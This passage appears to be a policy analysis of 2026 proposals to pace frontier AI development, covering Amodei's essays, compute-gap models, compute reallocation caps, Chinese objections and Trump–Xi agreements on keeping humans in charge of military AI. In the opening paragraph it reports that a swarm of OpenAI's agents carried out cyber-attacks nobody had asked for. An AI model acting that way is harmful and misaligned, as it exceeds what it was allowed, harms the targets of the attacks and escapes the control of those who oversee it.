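In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the United States should slow its own progress without giving up its lead. His reasons are that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyber-attacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

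In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group explains that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

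Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. In the simple model, a one-year lead requires a compute gap of 9 to 1, and a two-year lead requires 81 to 1. In Rhodium's enforcement scenario, the gap reaches 17 to 1 at most. Controls might therefore allow a slowdown of about a year, though that would use up most of the American lead. A two-year slowdown would need China's cooperation. The model may overstate the compute gap needed, because Chinese laboratories learn a lot from American models and their progress would probably slow somewhat if American progress did.

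In a more specific proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that auditors verify how AI companies use their compute, and that companies move some of it from improving their models' capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and that governments should use it to agree on something more lasting.

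In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. If every American company made the same cut and China changed nothing, a 12 to 1 American lead in research compute would fall to 3.6 to 1. Their method avoids wasting chips, since customers would use the compute that researchers gave up, but a country that slows down alone could quickly lose its advantage.

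Chinese officials reject the combination of cooperation and controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wants China's help in slowing AI while using restrictions to widen the American lead. The complaint is self-interested, but the plan does have a real weakness, because China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

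In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also thinks China would refuse an agreement that made it permanently second. He proposes using the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain limits that bind both countries. Washington could then give up export controls in exchange for verified restraint. This would work only if the controls hurt China and Beijing believed that Washington would lift them. China's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it would not place much value on renewed access to American chips, at least at that level of performance.

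Karpf (2026) adds an American objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow and arguing that society shouldn't trust the industry to regulate itself. Rules that froze the order of the leading companies would benefit Anthropic whatever Amodei's motives are. This is a reason for governments to set the limits, as Amodei's November proposals for legislation would partly have them do.

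### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have begun to cooperate on AI, but not on the race itself. In September 2026 they agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own.

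*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be hard to check because the same software can either advise an officer or act without one. A channel for discussing incidents is easier to set up and could help if one side suspected the other of sabotage.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disagreements that the meeting between Trump and Xi left unresolved. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American laboratories needed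 to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
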